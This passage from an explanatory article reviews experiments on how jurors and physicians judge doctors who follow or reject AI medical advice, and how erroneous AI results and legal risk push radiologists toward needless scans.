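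The radiologist was wrong in every version, so the experiment did not test how jurors treat a doctor who rightly rejects a false alarm. It also included no doctor who harms a patient by following wrong advice, as the man's physician would by inserting a drain the man did not need.

*How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to that situation. It repeats and extends a US experiment from *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021). Participants read about a doctor who followed or rejected an AI's advice and gave a cancer patient a standard or nonstandard dose of chemotherapy, which harmed the patient. They rated from 1 to 7 whether other reasonably careful doctors could have made the same decision.

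| Participants | Standard dose: with AI / against AI | Nonstandard dose: with AI / against AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1,202 US adults | 5.45 / 5.03 | 5.16 / 4.74 |
| 1,358 German adults | 5.24 / 4.94 | 4.80 / 4.73 |
| 248 German physicians | 6.03 / 5.79 | 6.07 / 5.31 |

The main comparison is between accepting and rejecting a recommendation, but a doctor who rejects a standard dose also departs from standard care. The table separates the effect of agreeing with the AI from the effect of giving standard care by grouping the ratings by the dose the patient received. US adults rated the doctor 0.42 points higher for agreeing with the AI, whichever dose the patient received. German ratings also tended to be higher when the doctor agreed, although two of the four differences could be due to chance. The German physicians' ratings are relevant because German judges rely heavily on medical experts appointed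 by the court.

### How legal risk could affect a hurried physician

These experiments measured how people judge doctors, and none tested whether fear of a lawsuit makes a hurried physician agree with AI. Such an effect is plausible, but it is an inference. A physician who doubts a label can check it further, reject it or accept it. If the physician rejects a label that turns out to be right, the record will show that they overruled a correct warning, whereas accepting it leaves no disagreement on file. When there is no time to check, legal risk therefore favours accepting the label. Almost a third of the radiologists in Del Gaizo's survey said they felt legally vulnerable if they overrode the AI.

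A small pilot study, *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists* (Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues, 2023), tested part of this reasoning. Radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays in four sessions and decided whether each patient needed a follow-up CT. They worked alone in the first session and saw invented AI results, 12 of them wrong, in the other three. In one of the AI sessions they believed that the hospital would delete the AI results, and in the other two that it would keep them in the patient's file.

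When the AI wrongly reported an abnormality, the radiologists ordered a needless CT 80.5% of the time if they thought the AI's result would be deleted and 86.0% if they thought it would be kept, compared with 51.4% without AI. Most of the increase therefore came from the wrong advice, not from the belief that the result would be kept. The analysis covered only five radiologists and eight such X-rays, so the difference between keeping and deleting the result amounts to about two decisions out of 40. The radiologists also knew that nobody could sue them, and Bernstein and colleagues did not put them under time pressure.

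The consequences of agreeing with the AI depend on the treatment. Bernstein, who also led the mock-jury experiment, worries about "defensive medicine", in which doctors order extra scans to protect themselves. An extra CT can show that the label is wrong if the patient is stable, but when a patient is too unstable to be scanned, agreeing may mean inserting a chest drain.

Telling jurors the AI's error rate could weaken the pressure on doctors to agree with the AI, since fewer mock jurors sided against the radiologist when they knew the rate. Bernstein's group also found that double-checking AI results could reduce a doctor's malpractice risk, according to Bettelheim, who wonders whether doctors can find the time. The law can, in principle, allow for limited time. Tacconelli and colleagues describe the standard in both countries as what a competent physician would do in the circumstances,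 with the knowledge and resources available. But the mock jurors in these experiments were not told that the doctor had only minutes to decide.
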